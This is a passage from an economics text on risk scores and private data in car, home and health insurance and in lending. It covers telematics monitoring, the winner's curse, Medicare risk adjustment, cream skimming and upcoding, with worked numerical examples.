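Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017), in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, analysed sensor readings, rather than claims, from an American programme. They found that monitoring reduced several kinds of unsafe driving but not the distance people drove. If the same was true of Jin and Vasserman's drivers, their claims fell because they drove more carefully, not because they drove less.

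### Why most drivers can refuse

In theory, hardly any driver should be able to refuse monitoring, according to an argument Paul Milgrom set out in 1981. Suppose three equally large groups of drivers cost 700, 800 and 900 a year to insure, and an insurer that cannot tell them apart charges 800. The safest drivers accept monitoring to prove they cost 700. The others now cost 850 on average, so the price for unmonitored drivers rises to 850, and the middle group accepts monitoring to get a price of 800. Only the riskiest group still refuses, so the insurer can infer that unmonitored drivers cost 900. This is also unravelling, but here drivers leave the group that keeps its data private.

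In practice, only about 15 per cent of eligible new customers in the three states that Jin and Vasserman examined most closely completed the programme. To explain this, they built a model in which each driver chooses an insurer, an amount of cover and whether to accept monitoring. They estimated that the average driver would need to gain $93 to accept it. If every driver in the example needs to gain 93, the safest group still accepts monitoring because it saves 100, but the middle group refuses because it would save only 50, and the unravelling stops.

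The $93 includes loss of privacy, the effort of driving carefully, the bother of installing the device and misunderstanding of the offer, and the data cannot be used to separate these. Some of the worry about privacy may be reasonable. Bailey's *Your Car Is Watching You* reports legal experts' warnings that other people can use connected-car data against drivers in court. Jin and Vasserman also found that riskier drivers dislike monitoring more, which makes the group that accepts it even safer.

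Competition also protects drivers who refuse to share their data. If the insurer charged them more to push them into the programme, they could buy from a rival that does not ask for data. Jin and Vasserman calculate that the insurer's most profitable surcharge for refusing would be only 2.7 per cent, and in fact it charged none. The most profitable surcharge is this small even though drivers are slow to switch insurers. The average driver passes up $284 a year, 36 per cent of the annual premium, by not taking a better offer elsewhere.

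The effect on other drivers' prices depends on how many people join. The insurer was monitoring about 3 per cent of all drivers in its markets. If those drivers cost 22 per cent less than the rest, as they did in the period after monitoring, removing them from the pool raises the average cost of those left by only about 0.7 per cent. But these programmes have grown. By 2017, insurers serving more than 60 per cent of the American market offered one, and the research firm J.D. Power reported in 2023 that 17 per cent of car insurance customers were taking part. Removing that share of drivers, with the same difference in cost, would raise the average cost of the rest by about 4 per cent.

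Insurers could also ask for less data. *Monitoring and Privacy in Automobile Insurance Markets with Moral Hazard*, a theoretical paper, models drivers who choose how precisely they are monitored and lose more privacy when monitoring is more precise. Some monitoring is worthwhile unless the privacy cost rises too fast. In one version, the insurer uses the record only after an accident, to decide how much to pay. At the liability claim rate given above, about nine in ten drivers would reveal no driving data in a given year. But the insurer would also have no driving data when setting the price, so this version would do little to reduce adverse selection.

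### Who gains from the data

Jin and Vasserman estimate that the programme created a total gain of $13.30 a year per driver in the market, or 1.7 per cent of premiums. Drivers gained $11.60 and the monitoring insurer gained $7.90, while its rivals lost $6.20 because some of their safest potential customers went to it. These figures account for a cost of $35 for each driver monitored. The same figures appear in an earlier draft, Jin and Vasserman (2019), as do the estimates of 30 per cent, $93 and $284.

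Most of the gain came from safer driving, which reduced accidents. Without it, the total gain would have been only $4.80. Better pricing raised the amount of insurance people bought by just 0.28 per cent, because everyone already had to buy the legal minimum. Where insurance is optional, the same data might do more to bring safe customers back into the market.

The insurer kept part of the benefit because its rivals could not see the scores. Suppose drivers normally pay 800 and one turns out to cost the insurer 560. A rival without the score still quotes 800, so the insurer can keep this driver by charging 740. In the actual programme, monitored drivers got an average renewal discount of 7 per cent, although they made 22 per cent fewer claims in that period. Other facts used to set the price already accounted for some of the difference. Drivers who earned a discount were less likely than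 others to leave when the price rose.

Private data do not always give an insurer this advantage. *Do Insurance Companies Possess an Informational Monopoly?* studied one Australian car insurer and found that customers who had stayed longer differed in risk, mostly because of facts that competitors could easily see, such as age and claims history. It found no evidence that hidden information kept customers with the insurer. A driving score contains much more information than an ordinary claims history, so the American result may be a better guide to telematics.

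### Should the insurer have to share its data?

A law could make the insurer share its scores with its rivals, who would then offer the safest drivers better prices. But the insurer pays for the data upfront, through the discount for joining, and recovers the money later from drivers it can charge more than they cost to insure. Jin and Vasserman simulated the programme under different rules. Profits are per driver in the market per year, and the gains in the last two rows are relative to the actual programme.

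| | Actual programme | Most profitable prices, private data | Most profitable prices, shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of drivers monitored | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Discount for joining | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Surcharge for refusing | none | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Insurer's profit | $46.50 | $61.20 | $49.30 |
| Competitors' profit | $149.20 | $138.20 | $147.10 |
| Gain to drivers | – | $4.70 | $2.20 |
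| Total gain | – | $8.40 | $2.90 |

With shared data, competitors offer monitored drivers much larger rewards for good scores, and the insurer has to raise its own. It then earns less from each score and cuts the discount for joining from 22.1 to 8.3 per cent. Fewer drivers accept monitoring, and drivers as a whole gain less than they would if the data stayed private. (Elsewhere the paper gives the surcharge under sharing as 0.8 per cent instead of 1.6.)

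Compared with the actual programme, sharing driving data with competitors increases monitoring and leaves drivers $2.20 better off. Sharing reduces monitoring only if the insurer would otherwise have raised its joining discount almost fivefold, and pressure from regulators and the company's own constraints had kept it from setting the most profitable prices. The simulation also assumes that competitors do not start their own programmes. Jin and Vasserman suggest a compromise similar to a patent, in which the insurer has exclusive use of the data for a short time and must then share them.

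### Data that drivers do not know they are giving

Many new cars can send driving data to the manufacturer without a plug-in device. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors and its OnStar subsidiary of collecting and selling data on drivers' locations and driving behaviour without informed consent. The buyers included consumer reporting agencies, whose files insurers use to set prices. The Commission's order, made final in January 2026, bars General Motors from giving these data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

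Texas sued the insurer Allstate in January 2025, alleging that a subsidiary had paid developers to put tracking software in their phone apps. Complaints about carmakers continued into May 2026, when InsuranceNewsNet's *High Car Insurance?* (2026) reported that drivers said they had not known their data was being collected or shared, which privacy policies disclosed only in fine print.

Selling data in this way removes much of what made the voluntary programme useful. Drivers who don't know they are being watched have no reason to drive more carefully, and safer driving produced 64 per cent of the gain in Jin and Vasserman's estimate. Nobody gets a discount for joining, and drivers who would have refused lose their privacy anyway. Any insurer can buy the data, so competition may give safe drivers more of the savings, but risky drivers can no longer find an insurer that doesn't know they are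 risky.

### How a better-informed rival causes losses

An insurer can lose money when a rival's predictions improve, even if its own stay the same. In the four-group example, half the members of a class cost 100 and half cost 200, and the first insurer charges them all 150. A rival that can tell them apart could attract the members who cost 100 by offering them a price of 120. The first insurer would then lose 50 on each remaining customer, even though it correctly estimated the average cost of the class.

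The same thing happens when both insurers have models and one is more accurate. Suppose one model classifies 90 per cent of these customers correctly and the other 70 per cent, and the models make their mistakes independently. If each insurer charges what it expects a customer to cost, the better one quotes 110 to customers it classifies as low-cost and 190 to the rest, while the weaker one quotes 130 and 170. Customers take the lowest quote, so the better insurer wins everyone it has classified as low-cost. The weaker insurer gets everyone else, and these customers cost 190 on average but pay about 156, so it loses an average of about 34 on each.

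A firm with less accurate predictions wins mainly the customers it has underpriced, which economists call the winner's curse. To avoid it, the weaker insurer has to account for the fact that a customer who accepts its quote has probably had a higher one from the better-informed rival. In the example, it would have to quote about 179 or 195 to break even on the customers it now gets. The better-informed insurer can then charge more than 110 and still win a low-cost customer, so unequal predictions can raise prices for safe customers as well as risky ones.

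### Car insurers in Rome

Cosconati and colleagues measured how much insurers' predictions differ, using data collected by Italy's insurance regulator. Their main sample is 124,428 liability policies that drivers in the province of Rome bought between 2013 and 2021 from an insurer that was new to them. Drivers must have this insurance, insurers may not refuse anyone, and the policies are nearly identical, so the main questions are which insurer each driver chooses and at what price. The study treats the ten largest insurers separately and groups the smaller ones as an eleventh.

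Italy's public record of drivers' accidents sorts them into 18 classes, but about 80 per cent of drivers are in the best one, so insurers have good reason to look for more information. Some, but not all, use a driver's occupation, marital status or yearly mileage. Insurers also price the same facts differently. One accident in the past five years adds €74 to the premium at one insurer and €181 at another.

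The regulator's data track drivers when they change insurers, so Cosconati and colleagues could estimate each driver's risk from several years of claims and check how closely each insurer's prices followed it. Because prices can also differ with costs or brand loyalty, the researchers built a model in which each insurer sees the driver's true expected claims plus a random error, then sets a price, taking into account which drivers will accept it. An insurer is more precise if its errors are typically smaller.

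The most precise insurer had a typical error of about €1,050 and the least precise about €1,640. Even the smaller error was more than twice the average premium of €478, so none of the insurers knew much about an individual driver. Across the eleven insurers, the less precise ones had riskier customers (a correlation of 0.78), as the winner's curse would predict. They also tended to spend less on serving each customer, which may be how they survived.

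Cosconati and colleagues simulated a public bureau that would collect every insurer's risk estimates, combine them, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and share the result with all insurers. They compared this with a market in which insurers know each driver's true risk and one in which a privacy rule makes every insurer's estimates as imprecise as the worst insurer's. The table shows their results, converted to euros per driver.

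| | Current market | Shared bureau | True risk known | Privacy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average premium | €461 | €362 | €343 | €442 |
| Change for the average driver | – | +€85 | +€92 | +€19 |
| Change for low-risk drivers | – | +€374 | +€631 | −€3 |
| Change for high-risk drivers | – | −€203 | −€447 | +€42 |
| Average cost of insuring a driver | €882 | €870 | €850 | €884 |

The bureau lowers prices partly because the best-informed insurers lose their advantage. Insurers with the same estimate also quote similar prices, so a small price cut is more likely to win a customer. Neither effect requires accurate estimates, which is why premiums also fall slightly under the privacy rule, where all insurers are equally ill-informed.

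The paper puts consumers' gain from the bureau at 15.7 per cent. The euro figures are easier to interpret, because the model has no option of going without insurance and the percentage depends on an arbitrary zero point. They also show a large transfer from high-risk to low-risk drivers, which the average hides. High-risk drivers would lose about €200 a year each, roughly as the theory of finer pricing predicts, and they do better under the privacy rule.

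The €12 saving in the cost of insuring a driver comes from matching drivers with more suitable insurers. Some insurers handle claims more cheaply than others, but in the current market risky drivers often go to insurers that have underpriced them. One insurer with especially risky drivers spends an estimated €3.16 for each euro of expected claims, compared with €1.37 at the most efficient insurer. The higher figure seems too large to be claims handling alone and may include costs the model leaves out. With a shared estimate of risk, efficient insurers can deliberately compete for risky drivers.

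A saving of €12 on each of Italy's 31 million policies would total about €370 million a year, but that is probably too high. The estimate is for new customers, whom insurers know least about, in a single province. In the model, each new customer is also worth between €858 and €2,132 to the insurer beyond the first premium, through renewals and sales of other policies. These amounts are calculated by assuming that insurers charged the most profitable prices, so an error in that assumption would also affect the simulated prices.

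The Italian and American studies, which share an author in Yizhou Jin, give different impressions of data sharing mainly because they cover different periods. Cosconati and colleagues take the precision of each insurer's predictions as given, so sharing causes no loss of information. Jin and Vasserman study data that would not exist unless an insurer paid to collect them. In the Italian simulation, the most precise insurers lose the most profit from the bureau, and Cosconati and colleagues accept that this could weaken those insurers' incentive to invest. A bureau might therefore work well for claims histories, which insurers collect anyway, but badly for driving scores.

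Sharing raw data would also achieve less than the simulated bureau. The Italian insurers' association wants drivers' public records to cover ten years instead of five and to include the size of each claim. Insurers would still analyse those records with different models, so their predictions would remain unequal.

### Pricing the risk of wildfire

Unequal predictions can leave American homeowners without cover because home insurers can stop selling in an area, whereas a poorly informed car insurer in Rome has to accept every driver who applies. *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?* (Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in California by comparing insurers that use detailed measures of wildfire risk with those that use coarse ones. It combines a commercial measure of wildfire risk for individual plots of land with the premiums implied by insurers' regulatory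 filings.

In areas of high risk, the insurers with coarse measures charged relatively high prices or did not sell at all. Boomhower and colleagues explain this by the winner's curse. Suppose that in one district 80 houses have an expected yearly fire loss of 250 and 20 have one of 3,000, so the average is 800. An insurer that prices by district charges 800, and a rival that can assess each house offers the safer owners 600. The first insurer is left with the 20 dangerous houses and loses 2,200 on each. If the regulator does not let it raise its price to 3,000, it will do better to leave the district. The 20 owners then depend on the better-informed insurer, which will not cover them either unless it can charge about 3,000.

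Wildfire makes the problem worse because insurers cannot quickly correct their mistakes. A car insurer with a poor model sees its claims rise within a year or two. A fire may not reach a district for decades and then destroy hundreds of houses at once, so insuring more houses there adds little independent evidence about the risk.

The pattern in the filings fits this explanation, but causation could also run the other way. A detailed pricing system is expensive, as Boomhower told Green, and an insurer that does not want to sell in fire-prone areas has little reason to buy one. Its coarse prices would then result from its decision to stay out of those areas.

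At the end of 2024, California changed its rules to let insurers use forward-looking catastrophe models to set prices. In return, they must cover more homes in fire-prone areas. Insurers can buy these models from the same few suppliers, which could reduce the gap between their predictions, as the Italian bureau would. However, an error in a widely used model would then affect many insurers at once.

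## Risk scores in health insurance: what they measure and how insurers respond

A risk score is a single number that predicts how much a customer will cost a health insurer. That cost depends partly on the policy, because people with generous cover see doctors more often and buy more medicine. Risk scores are based on what people spent under the policies they had, so they can be wrong about the same people under a different policy. Governments use these scores to decide how much to pay private insurers, which gives insurers a reason to look for the errors.

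### How Medicare scores a person's drug costs

Medicare is the American public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. Since 2006, private companies have sold its members prescription drug cover, known as Part D. Medicare pays these companies more for members with higher risk scores. *Beyond Statistics* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2016) examines what the scores measure.

The Medicare Part D risk score predicts a person's drug spending this year from the illnesses that doctors and hospitals recorded last year. One version starts with more than 14,000 disease codes, groups them into 167 conditions, and keeps the 78 that best predict spending. Each of these conditions has a weight, as do sex, each five-year age band, and the person's original reason for joining Medicare. The score is the sum of the weights that apply. People new to Medicare have no earlier Medicare records,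 so their scores use only the demographic weights.

Medicare scales the scores so that a representative member has a score of 1. For example, the weights might be 0.35 for a woman aged 75 to 79, 0.30 for diabetes and 0.15 for high blood pressure. A woman with both illnesses would score 0.80, so Medicare expects her to cost 20 per cent less than the representative member. Insurers bid to cover a member with a score of 1, and Medicare multiplies the average bid by each person's score. If the average bid were $1,000, the insurer would get $800 for her.

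A risk score's weights come from what people with each illness actually spent. That spending reflects both how much care they need and how much more or less they buy depending on how much of the bill their insurance pays. The score combines the two because its designers wanted to predict spending under the existing policy as accurately as possible, which doesn't require separating them.

### Who stops buying at the donut hole

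Einav and colleagues could separate the two because the standard Part D policy had a gap in cover, called the donut hole. In 2008 customers on that policy paid the first $275 of the year's drug costs, then a quarter of the cost until total spending reached $2,510, all of it in the gap from there to $5,726, and about 7 per cent after that. Many policies differed a little from the standard one, and the average customer's share rose from 34 to 93 cents per dollar on entering the gap.

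If the price had no effect on what people bought, the number of people at each level of annual spending would change smoothly around $2,510. But if some people buy less once they face the full price, unusually many should end the year close to that amount. The data showed a clear spike there. They covered 3.7 million person-years from 2007 to 2009, drawn from a random fifth of Part D members.

The people in the spike are those who respond most to the price. Average age rises steadily with drug spending but dips sharply at the start of the gap. The share of women also dips sharply there, and the chance of dying in the following year drops. Einav and colleagues conclude that younger people, healthier people and men are more willing to go without a drug when it becomes expensive.

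The average risk score shows no such dip. It rises smoothly through the start of the gap, so nobody could use it to identify the people who cut back. This is partly because differences in the illnesses it counts offset each other. Compared with the trend at lower spending, people near the gap were less likely to have high blood pressure (65.3 per cent against a predicted 67.4) and more likely to have asthma or chronic lung disease (19.1 against 17.8). The higher rate of lung disease also weakens the claim that the people who cut back are healthier. Their lower death rate is better evidence of that, although drug use could itself affect who dies.

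### How much the ranking changes

People near the start of the gap are a small part of the market. To estimate how much the policy matters for everyone else, Einav and colleagues used a model of drug purchases from *The Response of Drug Expenditure to Nonlinear Contract Design*, an earlier paper by Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf. They simulated 43,000 people under the 2008 policy and ranked them by spending in groups of 5 per cent. They then simulated the same people with the same illnesses under two other policies. One filled the gap by charging 25 per cent up to $5,726. The other removed the $275 deductible and charged 38.9 per cent up to the gap, which would cost the insurer the same on average.

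If everyone responded to prices in the same way, each person would keep the same rank. The table shows how many people stayed in the same group.

| Rank under the 2008 policy | Average spending | Same group with the gap filled | Same group with no deductible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15th to 20th percentile | $65 | 98% | 22% |
| 25th to 30th | $527 | 96% | 41% |
| 50th to 55th | $1,489 | 71% | 57% |
| 70th to 75th | $2,404 | 32% | 66% |
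| 80th to 85th | $2,843 | 29% | 78% |
| 95th to 100th | $7,394 | 79% | 98% |

Changing the deductible mostly reorders people who spend little, while filling the gap mostly reorders those who spend a lot. Einav and colleagues write that the vast majority of people stay in the same group, but by their figures the share across the whole population averages about 71 per cent with the gap filled and 61 per cent with no deductible.

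The simulation measures changes in rank, which can reflect only small differences in spending. The 70th to 75th percentile group spends only $186 a year less than the group above it, so many of the people who move swapped places with someone who spent almost the same. The simulation doesn't give the dollar difference between people with equal scores, which is what an insurer would care about.

### Two people with the same score

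Einav and colleagues describe each person with two numbers. One, written *λ*, is what the person would spend on health care with no insurance. The other, *ω*, measures moral hazard as the extra they would spend if insurance paid for everything. If the patient pays a share *c* of every bill, total spending is

*λ* + *ω*(1 − *c*).

Suppose Anna has a *λ* of 1,800 and an *ω* of 200, and Ben has a *λ* of 1,200 and an *ω* of 800. Anna needs most of her care, while Ben has minor complaints that he treats only when treatment costs him little.

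| Patient's share of the bill | Anna's spending | Ben's spending | Insurer pays for Anna | Insurer pays for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Half | 1,900 | 1,600 | 950 | 800 |
| All | 1,800 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |

A score fitted to spending under full cover predicts the same spending for Anna and Ben, and is exactly right about both. Suppose a private insurer then offers a policy that pays half of every bill, and the government pays the insurer 875 for anyone with this score, the average of what Anna and Ben cost it. The insurer loses 75 on Anna and makes 75 on Ben. More detailed records from the period of full cover would not help, because they could only improve the prediction of spending under full cover, which is already exact.

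### Cream skimming with a perfect score

Cream skimming means attracting customers who cost an insurer less than the payment it receives for them. Economists had usually blamed it on inaccurate risk scores, which better data could in principle correct. Einav and colleagues show that it can persist even when the score is perfect.

In their model, a public plan that pays for everything competes with a single private insurer. The private insurer can refuse all the extra care and pay only for *λ*. For each person who joins, the government pays it what that person would have cost the public plan, *λ* + *ω*. The insurer therefore gains *ω* before any refund, and would most like to enroll people such as Ben. But Ben also has the most to lose by joining, because he values his extra care at half its cost, or 400.

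The insurer can see each person's score but not their *ω*. It offers policies that authorise less care in return for a lower premium or a refund, and people choose between them. It does best by charging a premium of *t* − *ω*, where *t* is an amount it sets, which earns it a profit of *t* on everyone who joins. People join if their *ω* is at least 2*t*.

If the people with a score of 2,000 have values of *ω* spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, the most profitable *t* is 250 and half of them join. Ben takes a policy that authorises 1,200 of care and refunds him 550, which leaves him 150 better off after losing his extra care. The insurer receives 2,000, spends 1,200 on his care and 550 on the refund, and keeps 250. Anna would have to pay 50 and give up care worth 100 to her, so she stays in the public plan.

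The government pays 2,000 for Ben in either plan, so it saves nothing. But society gains 400, because Ben no longer uses 800 of care that he valued at 400. Here cream skimming moves the right people into the private plan, and the remaining inefficiency is that people with a smaller *ω* don't join. The government could attract them with a subsidy for each person who joins, but it would also pay the subsidy for people like Ben, who would have joined anyway. A subsidy of 500 would enrol everyone. If each dollar of public money costs society an extra 30 cents, a common estimate, the best subsidy in this example is only about 91, at which 59 per cent of people join.

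The model has only one insurer and separates necessary from optional care more cleanly than any real insurer can. Einav and colleagues present it as an illustration and do not show that insurers select people in this way. They suggest fitting a separate score to each type of contract, but that requires estimating how differently people respond to each one, which is much harder than recording what they spent.

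### Risk adjustment with an imperfect score

In many health insurance markets, insurers must accept every applicant and cannot charge sick people more, so they make money on healthy customers and lose it on sick ones. Risk adjustment is meant to remove the resulting incentive to avoid sick people by paying insurers more for enrolling people with higher risk scores.

Suppose everyone in the four-group market, where people cost 100, 200, 300 and 400, pays 250. With a perfect score, a regulator could take 150 from the insurer for each member of the safest group and 50 for each member of the next, and pay it 50 and 150 for each member of the other two. The insurer would break even on everyone and have no reason to prefer one customer to another. If the score can tell only the two safer groups from the two riskier ones, the insurer ends up with 150 for each safer customer and 350 for each riskier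 one. It makes 50 on people who cost 100 or 300 and loses 50 on people who cost 200 or 400, so it will look for the healthier people within each class.

Brown, Duggan and colleagues, in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?* (2014), studied how insurers responded when a risk score became better at predicting costs. Medicare members can choose a private Medicare Advantage plan instead of the traditional programme, which pays doctors and hospitals for each service. Medicare pays the private plan a fixed amount per person. Before 2004 that amount depended mainly on age, sex and similar characteristics, which accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in medical costs. In 2004 Medicare began to phase in a score with about 70 disease categories, which accounted for 11 per cent. Insurers can probably predict at least 20 to 25 per cent of the variation.

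Brown and colleagues use a small example to explain why the better score could fail to save money. In the example, a third of people are healthy, a third have cancer in remission and a third are having chemotherapy. An insurer can spend money, for example on targeted advertising, to attract only one of these groups.

| | Medical cost | Payment, old score | Payment, new score | Cost of attracting | Profit, old score | Profit, new score |
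|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Cancer in remission | 6 | 8 | 9.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Chemotherapy | 13 | 8 | 9.5 | 2 | −7 | −5.5 |

With the old score, the insurer targets healthy people, and the government overpays by 3 for each of them. With the new score, it targets people in remission, and the overpayment rises to 3.5. Costs vary far more among people with a serious diagnosis than among healthy people, so a score that brings a high payment for the diagnosis creates larger gaps between payment and cost for the insurer to exploit. The new score can also reduce the overpayment, which would fall to 2.5 if the two cancer groups cost 7 and 12 instead.

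Brown and colleagues used a national survey of about 11,000 Medicare members a year from 1994 to 2006, linked to their medical claims. They compared people who moved from traditional Medicare to a private plan with those who stayed, and calculated everyone's score with the new formula, even for years before it existed. Before 2004, the people who moved had scores 0.305 lower than those who stayed. Afterwards the gap closed by about a third, so insurers were enrolling people with more diagnoses. But the costs of people who moved also fell by more than $1,200 a year relative to what their scores predicted. They still cost less than the people who stayed, by about as much as before the change.

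A test using deaths gave a similar result. Members of private plans were 1.4 percentage points less likely to die in a given year than people in traditional Medicare, both before and after 2004. The old score accounted for about three quarters of that difference before 2004, and the new one for less than 30 per cent afterwards. Using the link between deaths and costs, Brown and colleagues estimated that overpayment from selection rose by $317 per person per year. Medicare was also paying private plans more generously overall by then, and including this brings the increase to between $736 and $988.

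The study found no sign of the intended saving. Its evidence that overpayments rose is weaker, because only about 1,500 people in the survey moved to a private plan and the new score determined only 30 to 75 per cent of payments during the years studied. In later work, Medicare's advisory commission found much the same selection in 2007 and 2008, but another group of researchers found that it had weakened.

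Private plans cannot refuse anyone, so they have to influence who applies and who leaves, for example through advertising. Medicare's formula had a single category for breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, although breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less to treat than prostate cancer. After 2004, women in this category became more likely to join private plans, while men did not. Members in poor health were also less satisfied with private plans than healthy members were, and more likely to go back to traditional Medicare.

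### Drug lists that deter unprofitable patients

An insurer can also deter patients through the terms of its policy. *Scope and Incentives for Risk Selection in Health Insurance Markets*, a comparison of several countries, lists charging a lot for drugs that unprofitable people use, imposing waiting times, requiring approval, and leaving out doctors whom people with particular illnesses prefer. These terms apply to everyone but make the policy much less attractive to some people than to others.

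Geruso, Layton and Prinz (2017), in *Screening in Contract Design*, looked for screening by insurers in the individual health insurance markets created by the Affordable Care Act. Insurers there receive risk adjustment and, at the time, also received reinsurance, which helped with the cost of very expensive patients. They used a large set of medical claims to calculate what an insurer would have earned from and spent on each person under these rules, then grouped people by the type of drug they took.

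For most groups of patients, the payments covered insurers' costs. A patient taking one class of angina drug, for example, cost about $24,000 a year and brought in about $25,000. But a patient taking a drug in the class that includes Copaxone, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, cost $61,000 and brought in only $47,000, a loss of $14,000 a year.

Geruso and colleagues then compared the drug lists of every plan sold in these markets in 2015 with those of large employers that pay their own workers' medical bills and gain nothing by deterring sick people. The comparison accounts for drugs that may be tightly restricted everywhere because they are poor value. The 5 per cent of drug classes with the least profitable users were about 30 percentage points more likely to be restricted than the employers' lists would predict. A plan might put the drugs in its most expensive tier, require approval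 before each prescription, or not cover them. For the multiple sclerosis drugs, patients could pay more than $1,000 a month themselves.

Plans restricted even cheap and generic drugs when the people who took them were unprofitable for other reasons. The restrictions were tightest on the most popular drugs in a class, which patients are most likely to look up before choosing a plan. Both patterns suggest that insurers were trying to deter these patients from enrolling, since an insurer that only wanted to save on drugs would restrict the expensive ones. Healthy people also lose, because nobody can buy a policy that would cover these drugs well if they became ill.

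The federal reinsurance payments ended after 2016, which removed some protection against expensive patients, and from 2018 the risk adjustment formula included some drug classes as well as diagnoses. The 2015 results therefore show how insurers respond to a gap in payments, but not which patients are unprofitable now.

### Recording more diagnoses

Insurers can also raise risk scores without changing who enrols. A private plan in Medicare Advantage gets more money for each diagnosis that counts toward its patients' risk scores, while traditional Medicare pays most doctors for the services they provide, regardless of diagnosis. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a doctor in traditional Medicare would record a patient as having diabetes, while a private plan would record the same patient as having diabetes with complications.

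*Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) estimates that people in private plans have risk scores 6 to 16 per cent higher than they would have in traditional Medicare. Because people who choose private plans may be sicker or healthier than those who don't, Geruso and Layton used the average score of everyone in a local market. That average wouldn't change when people switched between the two types of plan if both scored them the same way. If half the people in a county moved to private plans and the county's average score rose from 1.00 to 1.05 for no other reason, private plans must have raised their members' scores by about 10 per cent.

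Some of the added illnesses are real ones that doctors in traditional Medicare had no reason to write down, so not all of the extra coding is fraud. Medicare overpays either way, because it calculates the payment for each illness from the costs of patients in traditional Medicare. If it pays $10,000 for a score of 1, a 10 per cent higher score brings the insurer another $1,000 for the same patient. UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015) reports that the scores were highest in plans where the insurer and the doctors belonged to one organisation. In it, Geruso proposes giving less weight in the payment formula to the conditions that are easiest to exaggerate.

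This problem adds to the one that Brown and colleagues measured. A person's first risk score in a private plan is based on records from traditional Medicare, so Brown and colleagues' comparison of people who had just moved to private plans leaves out any extra coding afterwards.

### Can machine learning close the gaps?

Machine learning can predict medical costs better than traditional formulas. Kshirsagar, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate and Interpretable Machine Learning for Transparent Pricing of Health Insurance Plans*, tested this for the analytics company Lumiata and a large American insurer. They trained a model on data from a population of 14 million members and used it to forecast the costs of 648 employers' health plans. It performed 20 per cent better than the insurer's own pricing model and identified 84 per cent of the employers whose costs would be more than 5 per cent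 below what that model predicted.

A regulator could not simply use such a model to set payments to insurers. The model's most useful inputs were patients' past costs, and a formula that pays more for people who cost more last year would reward insurers for spending more. An insurer can use all of its data to decide whom to attract, so machine learning may improve its predictions more than the regulator's. *Computational health economics for identification of unprofitable health care enrollees* combined several machine-learning models and found that drug data still helped to identify people who would be unprofitable after risk adjustment. The regulator can use the same finding to correct its payments, as it did when it added drug classes in 2018, but then each extra prescription may earn the insurer money.

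The most accurate score is also not always the best basis for payment. Jacob Glazer and Thomas McGuire argued in 2000 that when scores are imperfect, payments should rise more steeply than predicted costs do. Suppose half of all people are sick and cost 300, the other half are healthy and cost 100, and a certain diagnosis is recorded for 80 per cent of the sick and 20 per cent of the healthy. People with the diagnosis cost 260 on average and the rest cost 140. If the regulator pays those amounts, an insurer gets 236 on average for a sick person and loses 64. If the regulator instead pays 367 for people with the diagnosis and 33 for the rest, the insurer gets 300 on average for a sick person and 100 for a healthy one, so it gains nothing by making its policy unattractive to sick people.

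This works only if the insurer can't selectively attract people with the diagnosis, since they would now bring in an average of 107 more than they cost. It also makes each recorded diagnosis more valuable to the insurer. A modeller who judges a score only by its prediction error would not consider either effect. Finocchiaro, Maio and colleagues (2021) make a similar criticism of machine learning in general in *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness*, writing that it traditionally treats people as data points "without agency".

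Medicare has recently made its risk scores for Medicare Advantage less detailed to make it harder for insurers to exaggerate how sick their members are. By 2026 it had finished phasing in a formula that drops about 2,000 diagnosis codes and pays the same for diabetes with or without complications. Medicare's advisory commission estimated in March 2025 that private plans would cost the programme $84 billion, or about 20 per cent, more that year than traditional Medicare would have spent on the same people. It attributed roughly half of this to selection and half to coding.

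Insurers and Medicare can both use software that reads doctors' notes. An insurer can search old records for illnesses that nobody coded. In May 2025 Medicare announced that it would audit every eligible private contract each year, using software to flag diagnoses that the records don't support and human coders to check the flagged diagnoses.

Machine learning helps least with the dependence of risk scores on the insurance contract, which Einav and colleagues found. A more flexible model fitted to the same claims would estimate more precisely how much people spent under the old policy, including the spending that was a response to its prices. Part D's coverage gap has since narrowed in stages, starting after 2010, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Does Closing the Donut Hole Reduce Financial Burdens*, found that this was associated with more use of prescription drugs among people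 who reached the gap. In 2025 a new law removed the gap and limited what a member pays in a year to $2,000.

Medicare had to set the 2025 scores using claims made under the old design. Analysts can calculate how much of those bills an insurer would have paid under the new rules, but not how much more medicine each person would buy once it was free after $2,000 of out-of-pocket spending. In the simulation by Einav and colleagues, filling the coverage gap changed the ranking mainly among the people who spent the most on drugs, who matter most to insurers' costs. As claims under the new design accumulate, Medicare can adjust the scores for this response. The scores will still be less reliable for an insurer that adds stricter approvals or a shorter drug list, because its members will spend differently from those in the claims data.

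## Machine-learning credit scores in lending

Lenders also rely on risk scores, because they bear the risk of default much as insurers bear the risk of a claim. Raising the interest rate can drive away the safest borrowers first, because borrowers who doubt they will repay have less reason to mind a high rate.

Suppose a lender pays 5 per cent for its funds and makes one-year loans. Half its applicants have a 5 per cent chance of default and half have a 25 per cent chance, and anyone who defaults repays nothing. If the lender can't tell them apart, it expects 85 per cent of borrowers to repay and must charge 23.5 per cent to break even. If the safer applicants will pay no more than 20 per cent, they go elsewhere, and the break-even rate for the rest is 40 per cent. A score that separated the two groups would let the lender offer the safer applicants about 10.5 per cent, while the riskier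 ones would still pay 40 per cent.

### When the price causes the default

Insurance customers usually pay the premium before any claim arises, so a high premium affects who buys a policy but not whether a house burns down. Borrowers pay interest after they receive the loan, and a higher rate makes the loan harder to repay. Suppose the riskier applicants have a 25 per cent chance of default at an interest rate of 20 per cent, and each extra percentage point of interest raises that chance by half a point.

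| Interest rate | Chance of default | Collected per 100 lent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 90.0 |
| 30% | 30% | 91.0 |
| 35% | 32.5% | 91.1 |
| 40% | 35% | 91.0 |
| 50% | 40% | 90.0 |

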